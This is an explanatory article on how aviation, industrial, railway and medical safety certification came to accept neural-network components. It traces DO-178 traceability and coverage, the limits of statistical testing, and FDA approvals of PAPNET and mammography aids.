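# How safety certification came to accept machine-learned components

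## What safety certification asks for and what a learned component is

Safety certification is a formal finding that a product meets set safety requirements. A public authority or an accredited assessor usually makes this finding, though for American cars the manufacturer does. Certification rules for software were designed for programs that engineers specify in writing before they code them. A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing out. For decades, most software safety standards did not allow for such components. Since about 2018, regulators and standards committees have begun to accept them under certain conditions. Typically, the model must stop changing once it is in use, it must have a narrow task, and the consequences of its failure must not be too serious.

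Aviation has the most fully documented version of the conventional approach, so a small piece of aviation software is a good example of how it works.

### An altitude callout, from hazard to approval

Many airliners carry a terrain awareness and warning system, a computer that alerts pilots when they are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. One of its simplest functions is a recorded voice that says "five hundred" as the aircraft descends through 500 feet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum standards for this equipment in a technical standard order, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2012), which is detailed enough to follow the callout nearly from start to finish.

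The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a function can fail and grade each by its effect. For the warning computer as a whole, the FAA grades simple loss of the function as "minor", but a false warning, misleading information or a loss the crew isn't told about as "major". A major failure might significantly cut safety margins or raise the crew's workload, while a minor one needs only actions well within the crew's capabilities, according to wording reproduced by Sassofia (2023), an aviation training firm. Unannounced loss is worse because the pilots keep relying on a computer that has stopped working.

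These grades lead to numerical targets. For small aircraft flying on instruments, the FAA's advisory circular *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) limits loss of the system to once per 1,000 flight hours, and misleading information from undetected failures to once per 10,000. Engineers can work towards such targets using the known failure rates of parts, but software has no such rates, because it does not wear out and a mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day. According to the same circular, engineers traditionally caught design errors by exhaustive testing, which becomes impractical or impossible once a system is complex.

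Safety standards instead use assurance levels, which demand more rigour the more harm a failure could do. Aviation has five, from A (strictest) to E. The FAA's circular puts software for the most comprehensive class of terrain warning system at Level C or stricter. Cars use ASIL A to D and industrial equipment uses SIL 1 to 4, where D and 4 are the strictest.

What a level means in practice comes from DO-178, the standard for airborne software published by the American standards body RTCA. Developers using it must link every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) describes. This is traceability. For the callout, the top of the chain is the FAA's own requirement: the voice must sound when the aircraft descends through 500 feet above the terrain or the nearest runway, and must not sound on the way up. (The FAA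 requires this on approaches without vertical guidance and recommends it on all of them.) A developer might refine that into something a programmer can use directly:

*If the previous height was above 500 feet, and the present height is 500 feet or less, and the callout has not yet sounded on this approach, play the recording.*

That sentence becomes a line or two of code, and anyone can check the code against it. The FAA also prescribes a test of the finished equipment. With the landing gear set for landing and the aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the system must give a single callout within one second of passing 500 feet. The aircraft loses 25 feet a second at that rate, so the callout must come by about 475 feet.

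Tests written from requirements don't check for behaviour that no requirement describes. Suppose a programmer left in a line that mutes the callout at one airport used for trials. No requirement mentions it, so probably no test would run it. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, would show that no test had reached that line. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how the coverage requirements increase with the level.

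| Level | Worst effect of failure | What the tests must cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | All requirements, every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | All requirements, every statement, both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | All requirements, every statement |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements only |
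| E | None | Nothing |

Statement coverage is weak. Hayhurst and colleagues give a two-line program in which a single test runs every statement but misses an "or" typed in place of an "and". Level A closes that gap by requiring modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The callout has three conditions, so four tests are enough: one with all three true, and three with a different condition false each time. Testing every combination would take eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 36 inputs, a length that occurs in real avionics, has about 69 billion combinations. Testing them all at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while the Level A criterion needs at least 37 tests. Other fields use this kind of coverage too, and NASA's software handbook lists it for the strictest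 grade of car software.

The manufacturer then sends the FAA a statement of conformance, the test report, the plan for the software work and a summary of what the team did, and keeps the detailed records ready for inspection. The FAA's authorisation covers only the box. Installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval, and the FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000) includes ground and flight tests in that approval.

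DO-178 is a means of compliance, a method that the authority accepts for showing that a requirement is met. No law forces a manufacturer to use it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same words in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that an alternative must give equivalent safety and that the agency must approve it. These documents therefore did not ban neural networks, but a company that wanted to fly one would have had to invent its own method and persuade the authority that it was as good. That was a discouraging prospect when every competitor was using the standard route.

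### Who makes the finding

In aviation, the authority decides whether to approve a product before it enters service. The roles of authority and industry overlap somewhat, because the FAA also delegates work to designees, people outside the agency whom it authorises to make findings on its behalf. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) lists designees among its intended readers.

In a second arrangement, a private body does the assessment. In Europe, makers of most higher-risk medical devices and some machines submit their evidence to a notified body, usually a company that a national government has designated. The maker pays for the assessment and cannot sell the product without the certificate.

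American car makers certify their own vehicles. In reply to a Tennessee manufacturer who wrote in November 1971 about the lamps on its tow-truck bodies, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained that it does not "approve" vehicles and that a 1966 Act makes the manufacturer responsible for conformance. Under the current system, as NHTSA (2020) restated, federal standards set a minimum level of performance, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets it, and the agency uses the official test procedures for its own compliance checks. The manufacturer needs a reasonable basis for certifying, but according to SEMA, a trade association for aftermarket parts, engineering analysis or computer simulation can be enough without a crash test. European car makers, by contrast, need type approval from a national authority before they can sell a model.

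When a new technology needs prior approval, an authority with no accepted method for assessing it can keep it off the market by withholding approval. Self-certification lets the manufacturer sell the product unless a standard prevents it, and the regulator learns how well it works after it goes on sale.

### Process evidence and outcome evidence

The rules for the terrain warning system rely on two kinds of evidence. Process evidence shows that a team developed the product in a prescribed way, by writing and tracing requirements, reviewing code and measuring coverage. Outcome evidence shows how the finished product performs. The one-second callout test is outcome evidence. So is a test in the 2012 order, in which the manufacturer must feed the system the flight paths of 13 real crashes between 1985 and 1997 and show that the aircraft would have cleared the terrain if the pilot had reacted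 one second after the warning and pulled up at a set rate. The FAA later replaced the order with *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), which moved the detailed tests into an industry document but kept both kinds of evidence.

Outcome evidence is more direct than process evidence, but showing that a failure is rare takes many hours of operation. To show from flight alone, with 95% confidence, that misleading information occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 flight hours without a case. Changing the software would put that count in doubt. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software, and that this is partly why the industry relies on structural coverage. Process evidence is also limited, because a team can follow every step and still build the wrong thing.

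Sectors mix the two differently. Certification of airborne software relies heavily on process. American car standards mostly set performance thresholds for the finished vehicle, and medical regulators give great weight to results in patients.

### The same callout as a neural network

Engineers would not normally use a neural network for the callout, because the rule fits in one sentence. Networks are useful where nobody can write the rule, such as for spotting a runway in a camera image. But using one for the callout makes the comparison easy.

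Take the ten latest height readings as inputs, x₁ to x₁₀. Pass them to eight "neurons", each of which multiplies every input by a number of its own, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero:

hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₁₀x₁₀)

A final neuron combines the eight results in the same way and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1. If the value is above 0.5, the recording plays. The multipliers are called weights. Counting the constants, this network has 97 adjustable numbers (88 in the first layer and 9 in the last), which determine what it does. Networks for camera images have millions of these numbers.

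Engineers use a training program to set the 97 numbers. They collect recorded flights, label each moment "call" or "do not call", and start with random weights. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The program runs batches of examples through the network, measures the error, calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it. It goes through the whole training set many times. After each pass, the engineers check the network on a separate validation set, because a network can overfit, meaning that it memorises its examples and does badly on anything else. At the end, they measure its performance on test data that played no part in the training. They want the network to generalise, meaning that it performs well on inputs outside the training data.

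At this point the engineers can freeze the model. The weights stay fixed, and on suitable hardware the same input always gives the same output, as the trade publication The Air Current notes in its glossary. A model that instead keeps learning in service adjusts its weights to new flights, and may come to behave differently from the version the authority examined. Even a frozen model is awkward to update. When engineers change conventional software, the FAA has them analyse the impact of the change and repeat whatever verification it calls for. Retraining can shift all 97 numbers at once, so no part of the model is obviously unaffected. Bello and colleagues write that any change after freezing reopens the entire qualification.

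Good test results can also mislead. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) developed a small network for aircraft lighting and assessed it against aviation's certification methods. The network identifies an LED's colour from the electrical curve of the device plugged into a socket, for use in cabin lights (Level D) and emergency lights (Level A). Their hazard analysis rated driving another device as though it were an LED as catastrophic, because this could start a fire. They trained and validated the network on 1,600 curves, from 20 LEDs in each of four colours, and it scored perfectly. When they tested it on motors and empty sockets, it got every one wrong, mostly while assigning 100% probability to its answer. On artificially aged LEDs it was right 83.3% of the time.

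Luettig and colleagues put a second network in front of the first to reject unfamiliar inputs, and it caught the motors and empty sockets. They also varied cable length and temperature to cover the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. During those tests, neither network caught a different type of green LED, which nobody had thought to include and which behaved electrically like a blue one.

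### Where the chain breaks

The callout network contains some ordinary code, a few loops that multiply and add. That code traces to a requirement such as "compute the output of the network", but it would be the same if the network had learned to recognise LEDs. Everything specific to the callout is in the weights, and no weight corresponds to "not on the way up". *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* says the DO-178 process breaks down here because developers cannot pass the requirement down to explicit lines of code.

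DO-178 has a category called parameter data items for numbers kept apart from the code, which the FAA treats as configuration data. Luettig and colleagues used it for their weights. The category suits a value like the 500 in the callout, which a reviewer can compare with the requirement, but the reviewer has no requirement to compare with a weight of −0.37.

Structural coverage also fails, but less obviously. Every input goes through the same loops, so one test flight runs practically every statement, whether the weights are good or useless. The team would quickly reach full statement coverage and learn almost nothing. An unwanted behaviour like the muted airport could still be spread across the 97 numbers without leaving any line unexecuted.

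In practice, the labelled flights also become the requirement, because they now define what the callout should do. If the collection contains no aborted landings, nothing has trained the network to stay silent in a climb. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the data are complete. Luettig and colleagues found no accepted measure of how much test data is enough, and listed this among the unresolved gaps in their own safety argument. EASA's later work on "learning assurance" is largely an attempt to supply the missing checks on data and training.

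The part of the file about outcomes carries over to the network much better. The hazard grades do not depend on how anyone built the callout, and the network can pass the same test at 1,500 feet per minute. A regulator used to judging finished products therefore had less to rethink than one used to tracing requirements to code. But a pass is weaker evidence for the network than for the conventional version. A reviewer can read the conventional version's three conditions and see that none involves descent rate, so a correct callout at 1,500 feet per minute is good evidence about callouts at 1,400 or 2,000. For the network, evidence about other descent rates has to come from more tests.

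## 1990 to 2010: why software safety standards excluded neural networks

For most of these two decades, the standard for airborne software was DO-178B, which RTCA published in 1992. It did not mention neural networks, but it required evidence that their developers could not supply. The main industrial and railway standards mentioned artificial intelligence in one line of a table, and engineers have often read that line too broadly.

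### The wording of the standards

Under DO-178B, developers write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. At Levels A to C, developers must trace the code to the low-level requirements. Engineers who train a neural network have no low-level requirements to trace to, because training takes the place of writing them.

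At Level D, the tests need to cover only the high-level requirements, so a small network with a minor function could have come fairly close to meeting the standard.

RTCA kept this scheme when it replaced DO-178B with DO-178C in 2011. It also issued supplements that adapt the standard to model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proofs about programs), which its core text does not fully cover, but it issued none for machine learning. Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2021), count these supplements among the most important documents for avionics developers.

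IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of its software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in December 1998 and revised it in 2010. An annex lists techniques and rates each one from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each of four safety integrity levels (SILs). In a late draft, IEC (1997), the table on software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", which has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at SILs 2, 3 and 4. The 2010 edition has the same entry and ratings.

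Under the draft's definition, developers may use a "not recommended" technique, but they should give their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. The same applies if they leave out a "highly recommended" technique. On paper, then, using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 3 required the same kind of justification as writing the program in a language without strong type checking.

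The entry also covers less than is often assumed. Most nearby entries in the table are techniques for handling faults while software is running, such as error-correcting codes and recovery blocks. The next entry, "dynamic reconfiguration", covers systems that rearrange themselves around a failure, and it has identical ratings. The likely objection to both is that the system could respond to a fault in a way that no assessor had examined. This objection does not apply to a frozen network that reads a gauge. The standard's description of the technique is even rather favourable. It states that AI-based systems may support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system", as quoted in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices.

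People who cite the entry often omit the words "fault correction". Analog Devices summarises it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1, as do Milburn and Erskine (2019) in a paper on autonomous railways.

The 2011 edition of the European railway standard, EN 50128, has nearly the same entry but is one level stricter. It marks AI fault correction "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards and makes no recommendation at SIL 0, the grade below. Much as in the industrial standard, a developer who uses the technique must explain why, according to *CENELEC EN 50128*, a guide from AdaCore, a company that makes programming tools. The European standards body CENELEC replaced EN 50128 in November 2023 with EN 50716, *Railway Applications*. A draft amendment, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), gives the entry's current title as "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". The committee presumably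 changed the wording because the old version did not clearly cover learned components.

### Practice was stricter than the text

The rest of the standard assumes software that people can read, so a frozen network would not have passed an assessment even if its developer had argued that it was not "fault correction" and that the entry did not apply. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2023), has them check that the design is comprehensible to its developers and to others who must understand it, that its notation is unambiguous, and that the safety functions are as simple as practicable. These checks apply at every level, including SIL 1, where the table neither recommends nor discourages AI. The guide allows alternative techniques that meet the "spirit" of the standard, if the assessor finds them appropriate. But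 Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, meaning software whose internal workings are not open to analysis, and that people often regard trained models as black boxes.

In aviation, few people were asking for approval of neural networks. At a NATO symposium in Lisbon in May 1991, only five of the 31 papers on applications dealt with them. Most of the others described expert systems, which apply rules written by people. Edward Gliatti of the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, who evaluated the meeting in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), found that most of the work was still in the laboratory. He also thought that verification methods had to improve before anyone could show users that the technology worked.

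Two years later, *Artificial intelligence and expert systems for avionics* (Harrison, Saunders and Saraceni, 1993) considered certification directly, drawing on a report written for the FAA's Technical Center. By then, researchers had flown AI-based pilot systems that performed very well and behaved deterministically. According to Schweiger and colleagues, the 1993 paper judged these systems hard to certify because they had too many possible inputs, they lacked the intermediate documents that certification relies on, and no approved tools existed for building them. It still concluded that deterministic knowledge-based systems could meet DO-178B, but it described systems "with learning capability" as "unlikely to appear in civil aircraft".

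In 1993, the distinction that mattered was whether a system learned, and plenty of artificial intelligence that did not learn was considered acceptable. The prediction held for about three decades, but its intended scope is less clear. "Learning capability" most naturally describes a system that keeps learning in flight, while Schweiger and colleagues read it as referring to neural networks in general. The prediction was also a forecast by researchers, with no regulatory force.

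Some people wanted to change the standards. *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (Broderick, 1997), a report for NASA, proposed supplementing the existing rules for software quality with tools for evaluating neural networks at each phase of development.

Outside aviation, companies were already selling neural networks for safety-related work. In *Industrial Use of Safety-Related Artificial Neural Networks* (2001), a survey commissioned by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, Paulo Lisboa of Liverpool John Moores University reported products in routine use for fire detection in office buildings and for cancer screening, where American regulators had approved some on clinical evidence. Kurd and Kelly cite the survey in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* and describe uses in medicine, industrial process control and defence. They write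 that the networks had only advisory roles because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. This is slightly oversimplified, since a fire detector that raises an alarm does more than advise. In Britain's rail industry, the safety body RSSB was still looking for possible applications in its project *The use of neural networks in the rail industry* (2003).

On balance, practice seems to have been stricter than the text of the standards. Most of the evidence is indirect, though. It shows where companies chose to use neural networks, but gives little indication of whether assessors ever rejected one.

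### Trial assessments by Aston University and Lloyd's Register

The most practical work of the period came from Aston University in Birmingham and Lloyd's Register, a commercial assessor of safety and quality. *Practical assessment of neural network applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) presents guidelines that would let an assessor trained on conventional software judge a neural network, and describes trying them on two real projects.

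The guidelines treat the training data as part of the program, so developers must control it like any other project document. They must also record the random numbers that start each training run so that someone else can repeat it. Because training can settle on a poor solution, the guidelines recommend several runs from different starting points. For safety-critical uses, the guidelines call for the finished system to check for inputs unlike its training data.

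The guidelines cover only two common types of network. Paven (1996), in a thesis from the same project, explains that a framework general enough for every type might miss serious mistakes specific to one. The guidelines estimate that the two types made up 70 to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control, the fields where Lloyd's Register expected most safety-critical uses.

One of the two projects was Questar, a sleep monitor from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments that doctors were already using as a diagnostic aid. It used recordings of brain activity to score how awake the patient was, second by second. It analysed a night's sleep in ten seconds, compared with about an hour for an expert working by hand. The assessors praised the developers for comparing it with hand-scored recordings on 7,200 test samples and trying it under clinical conditions, but were less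 happy that the team had set its performance targets only at the end of the project. The network's confidence estimates were unreliable on new data. It also tended to label unfamiliar recordings as "wakefulness", and nothing in the working product checked for them. Nobody knew how well it would work with a different type of recorder.

The other project was an early prototype for controlling a car engine. The assessors found that its performance requirements were incomplete and that its design was hard to trace to them. The developers had also made a standard assumption about noise in the data without checking it.

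Nabney and colleagues concluded that developers who work methodically and test properly should be able to verify a neural network about as effectively as conventional software. Two projects are thin support for that conclusion, especially since one was unfinished and the other was only an advisory system for doctors. Nabney's group had not yet worked out how their method related to safety integrity levels. They also conceded that few useful tests existed for weaknesses in data, and that relying on rules of thumb was undesirable where the highest integrity was needed.

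Even so, the trials suggest that assessors could find some of a network's faults. They used ordinary methods to find the late targets and poor documentation, which any software assessor would recognise as faults. They could also see the problem with the unfamiliar recordings, but they had no accepted way to measure how serious it was.

### Requirements that exist only in the data

One of the three technical reasons people gave for excluding learned components was that their requirements lie in the training data, where nobody can trace them. Schweiger and colleagues take this point from a 2020 report by an aerospace research consortium, which found that the data "invisibly" contain requirements that people would otherwise have written down.

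Nabney and colleagues answered this by comparing the training program to a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. In this analogy, the weights are like machine code, which people don't normally read either. The training program is conventional software and fairly small, so assessors can check it in the usual way.

Training data are like source code, and a trained network is like machine code, but only up to a point. Engineers can leave machine code largely unread because they have reviewed the source code, which determines what the program does for every input. Training data determine the right answer only for the examples they contain. Between those examples, the network's behaviour depends on the type of network and how the training went, and reviewers have no document to check it against.

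A better objection, from the engine project, is that conventional engine controllers already took much of their behaviour from data. Engineers ran an engine, adjusted ignition timing and fuel until they were satisfied, and entered the results in lookup tables. Each input typically had 16 bands, so a table for speed and load would have 256 cells, many of them without a measurement. The controller filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between known values. Cars with these tables were already on the road, even though no written requirement explained why a particular cell held a particular number.

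The table's advantage is locality. A reviewer can look at any cell and ask an engineer about it. If two neighbouring cells hold 10 and 14, the value between them cannot be 30, and changing one cell does not affect distant ones. A neural network guarantees none of this unless someone proves it separately.

The argument about traceability is valid but narrower than it first appears. Developers of a neural network can still state high-level requirements, such as how often the sleep monitor must agree with an expert, and test against them. They cannot supply the layer of detail that a reviewer would check line by line. This gap is serious at Level A but much less so at Level D, where DO-178B does not require anyone to verify that layer.

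### Coverage without information

The previous section's callout network showed that a single test can run practically every line of a network's code. Neuron coverage, a natural alternative, is nearly as easy to satisfy as code coverage.

Many networks in the 1990s used smooth functions in their neurons, with no "if" statements. Every neuron produced an output for every input, so a single test exercised them all. In the callout network, each of the eight neurons outputs zero when its total is negative, so a tester could also require tests that turn every neuron both "on" and "off". Two tests can be enough, if each neuron is on in one and off in the other.

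But each combination of neurons that are on gives a different linear formula for calculating the final neuron's total from the ten height readings. Eight neurons allow 2⁸, or 256, combinations, so two tests could satisfy the neuron criterion while trying only two of the 256 formulas. Testing all 256 would be possible here, but with 1,000 neurons, the number of conceivable combinations has 302 digits.

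No one tests every path through a large conventional program either, and full coverage has never shown that software is correct. Coverage mainly helps expose stray code, such as the line that muted the callout, but a network's unwanted behaviour has no corresponding line to find.

Coverage was an obstacle because a neural network would have met DO-178B's formal coverage objective with very little effort, and the standard had no more informative measure to use instead.

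### The limits of testing

When requirements and coverage are of little help, a developer cannot rely on testing alone to show that software has a very low failure rate. Two papers from 1993 explain why: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London.

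The calculation behind the previous section's figure of 30,000 flight hours is short. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. The table repeats the calculation for IEC 61508's limits on dangerous failures in systems that operate continuously.

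| Target | Highest allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 units running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic failure in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342 years |

These figures apply only if the test has no failures. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test in the last row would have to run for 4.7 billion hours.

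Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for n hours without failing, should give it only about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours. To believe in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of realistic length, a person must already have had strong reasons to believe it before the test.

Redundancy does not easily reduce the testing required. Two separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together if their failures were independent. But Butler and Finelli point out that independence is an assumption, and confirming it by experiment would take as much testing as measuring the very low failure rate directly.

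The same problem applies to conventional software, where the standards avoided it more than they solved it. The committee behind DO-178B considered methods for estimating software failure rates and found that they could not give the required confidence. Authorities instead accepted process evidence, which gives reasons for confidence that don't depend on counting hours, although nobody has shown that following the process produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

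The statistical argument therefore excludes learned components only when combined with the arguments about requirements and coverage. An authority could accept conventional software without proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate because it also had evidence from the development process. For a network, much of that evidence was missing or uninformative, so approval had to depend far more on testing, which could not provide enough evidence at the strictest levels.

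Nabney and colleagues thought that the statistical character of networks might be an advantage, since safety cases usually set limits on the probability of failure. Alongside other methods, IEC's draft of the industrial standard recommended probabilistic testing at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommended it at SIL 4. Many engineers remained doubtful, and Ladkin describes the statistical evaluation of safety software as still controversial in 2024.

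The 3/n rule also requires test conditions that match real use. If the sleep monitor had made no mistakes on its 7,200 samples, and the samples had been independent, the rule would have put its error rate below about 1 in 2,400, but only for patients and recorders like those in the test.

Testing can be enough when a component is so small that engineers can try every input, which DO-178B allowed for simple, isolated software. Two inputs of 8 bits each have 65,536 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. Ten height readings of 12 bits each have about 10³⁶, too many to test. Schweiger and colleagues count fully testable components among the few AI applications that were ready for aircraft in 2021.

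Testing could show that a component met a modest reliability target such as SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. A thousand units could together collect the necessary operating hours in under two weeks, if the conditions were representative and someone noticed every failure. The limits of testing were therefore a strong reason to keep neural networks out of flight controls, but a weak reason to exclude them from functions whose failure would do little harm.

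## 1995 to 2015: neural networks approved as medical devices on clinical evidence

On 8 November 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved PAPNET, a product built around a neural network that helped laboratories find signs of cervical cancer they had missed. Aviation still had no accepted way to assess a neural network. In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer aid for reading screening mammograms (breast X-rays), which had also learned from examples. Both manufacturers needed approval before they could sell their products, but the FDA asked for a different kind of evidence than aviation regulators did.

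### PAPNET

In a Pap test, a doctor takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches them for abnormalities under a microscope. A slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells, and as few as a dozen may be abnormal, according to FDA Consumer's *New Devices Aim at Improving Pap Test Accuracy* (1996). Laboratories missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*.

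PAPNET learned from digitised images of slides. It scanned slides that a cytotechnologist had already classified as normal, picked the 128 cells or clusters most likely to be abnormal, and produced enlarged colour images of them for a cytotechnologist to review. It picked 128 from every slide, healthy or not, so it never gave a diagnosis.

The approval was equally narrow. The FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) covers only the rescreening of smears "previously reported as negative", in addition to a laboratory's usual quality control. The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously for approval but stressed that doctors must not use PAPNET to diagnose cancer.

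FDA had set out the evidence it wanted in *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994). Most of the guidance was about how to measure accuracy. FDA asked manufacturers to define a hypothesis in advance, test the final production model at three to five sites, and keep the people reading slides from knowing the other method's results. It also asked for a hazard analysis and software documentation, and warned that "black box" devices with little or no human intervention might need extra software validation.

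Neuromedical Systems, the manufacturer of PAPNET, submitted results from 12,052 samples and 10,003 patients at ten laboratories, according to The Gray Sheet's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*. In one test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET detected 517 of the 534 abnormal smears, or 97%.

*Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears* (Koss, Sherman and colleagues, 1997) describes a second test in detail. The test started with 228 women who had invasive cervical cancer or high-grade precancerous lesions. The laboratories retrieved 487 earlier smears from these women that they had reported as negative. Using PAPNET, reviewers found missed abnormalities in the smears of 72 women (31.6%). Without the debatable categories, in which cells look atypical but may not indicate disease, the figure was 44 women (19.3%).

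These slides came from archives. In its nonbinding 1994 guidance, the FDA said that it would treat such retrospective studies only as feasibility studies. The agency was more lenient with PAPNET than this guidance suggested, unless other parts of the application made up for the reliance on retrospective evidence.

The FDA later let the company claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times more missed abnormalities than people re-examining the same number of slides, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. The Armed Forces Institute of Pathology tried PAPNET on 5,478 smears that its staff had read as normal. O'Leary reported in *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears* that only 11 contained abnormal cells that the first reader had missed, and none showed a precancerous lesion. Both results can be true if people re-examining slides find so few missed abnormalities that several times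 as many is still a small number. PAPNET cost $40 a smear. Its approval ended in June 2009, for reasons not given in the FDA record.

### The first mammography aid

R2 Technology's ImageChecker M1000 scanned mammogram films with a laser and looked for two signs of cancer: clusters of bright spots, which can be calcium deposits, and masses with lines radiating from them. Its developers trained it on only several hundred cases, according to the review *Expanding Horizons*.

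The radiologist had to read the films as usual first, then switch on ImageChecker and look again at the areas it marked. The intended-use statement in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes the aim as "minimizing observational oversights".

The manufacturer's clinical studies of ImageChecker covered more than 40,000 mammograms. The FDA (1998) reported that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It estimated that radiologists overlooked about half of the 20 cancers they missed without the device, while the other half looked benign. If the gains came from the overlooked cancers, ImageChecker helped radiologists find about eight in ten of them.

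Other early studies were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a later review, describes a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and the software could have cut those misses by 77%. The 77% figure assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark. In Freer and Ulissey's prospective study of 12,860 patients, radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the software's marks. They still found 49 cancers with the software, compared with 41 before they looked at its marks. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. That is about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, which many doctors would consider worthwhile.

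The FDA therefore had reason to expect more false alarms. In the approval study for a similar product, ten radiologists recalled 18.1% of cases with the aid and 15.1% without it, according to Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*.

### Why the FDA could approve them

American law requires reasonable assurance, based on valid scientific evidence, that a device is safe and effective. A manufacturer could meet this standard with a clinical trial, without tracing each weight in a neural network to a requirement. In January 1996, the Food and Drug Administration had no general software policy in force, only a draft that was several years old.

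At a public workshop that month, several participants wanted computer aids to explain their decisions, according to the FDA's meeting summary (1996). Others replied that explanations of hard cases would rarely be simple, and that users really needed to know how accurate and consistent the aid was. The PAPNET approval fits the second view.

Measuring accuracy was also practical for these devices, because the error rates that mattered were a few per cent or more. PAPNET's result of 517 out of 534 puts its true detection rate at roughly 95 to 98% for smears like those in the test, which is precise enough to be useful when people miss about 30%. By contrast, the failure rates allowed for critical airliner systems are far too low to confirm by testing.

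The human reader also made approval easier. If PAPNET missed an abnormal cell, the patient was no worse off, because the laboratory had already reported her smear as negative. The workshop summary records the view that a device that only aids diagnosis should not have to meet the standards for one that makes the diagnosis itself.

This reasoning assumes that people read just as carefully when they know a computer will check their work. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories warned at the workshop that they might become complacent and detect less.

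The FDA eventually allowed a device to replace the human reader for some slides. AutoPap, a rival to PAPNET that used pattern recognition and statistical classification, also began as a rescreening aid. Its manufacturer then asked the FDA to let it clear some slides with no human review. The FDA's advisers rejected this in September 1996, as Citeline's *In Brief* reports, and the company came back with prospective data. The agency later let AutoPap pass up to 25% of slides as normal, after a study of more than 25,000 slides at five laboratories, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

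### Mammography aids in ordinary clinics

In 2001, American radiologists used computer aids for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for the aids in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using them for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. These figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), the larger of two major studies of how the aids performed in practice.

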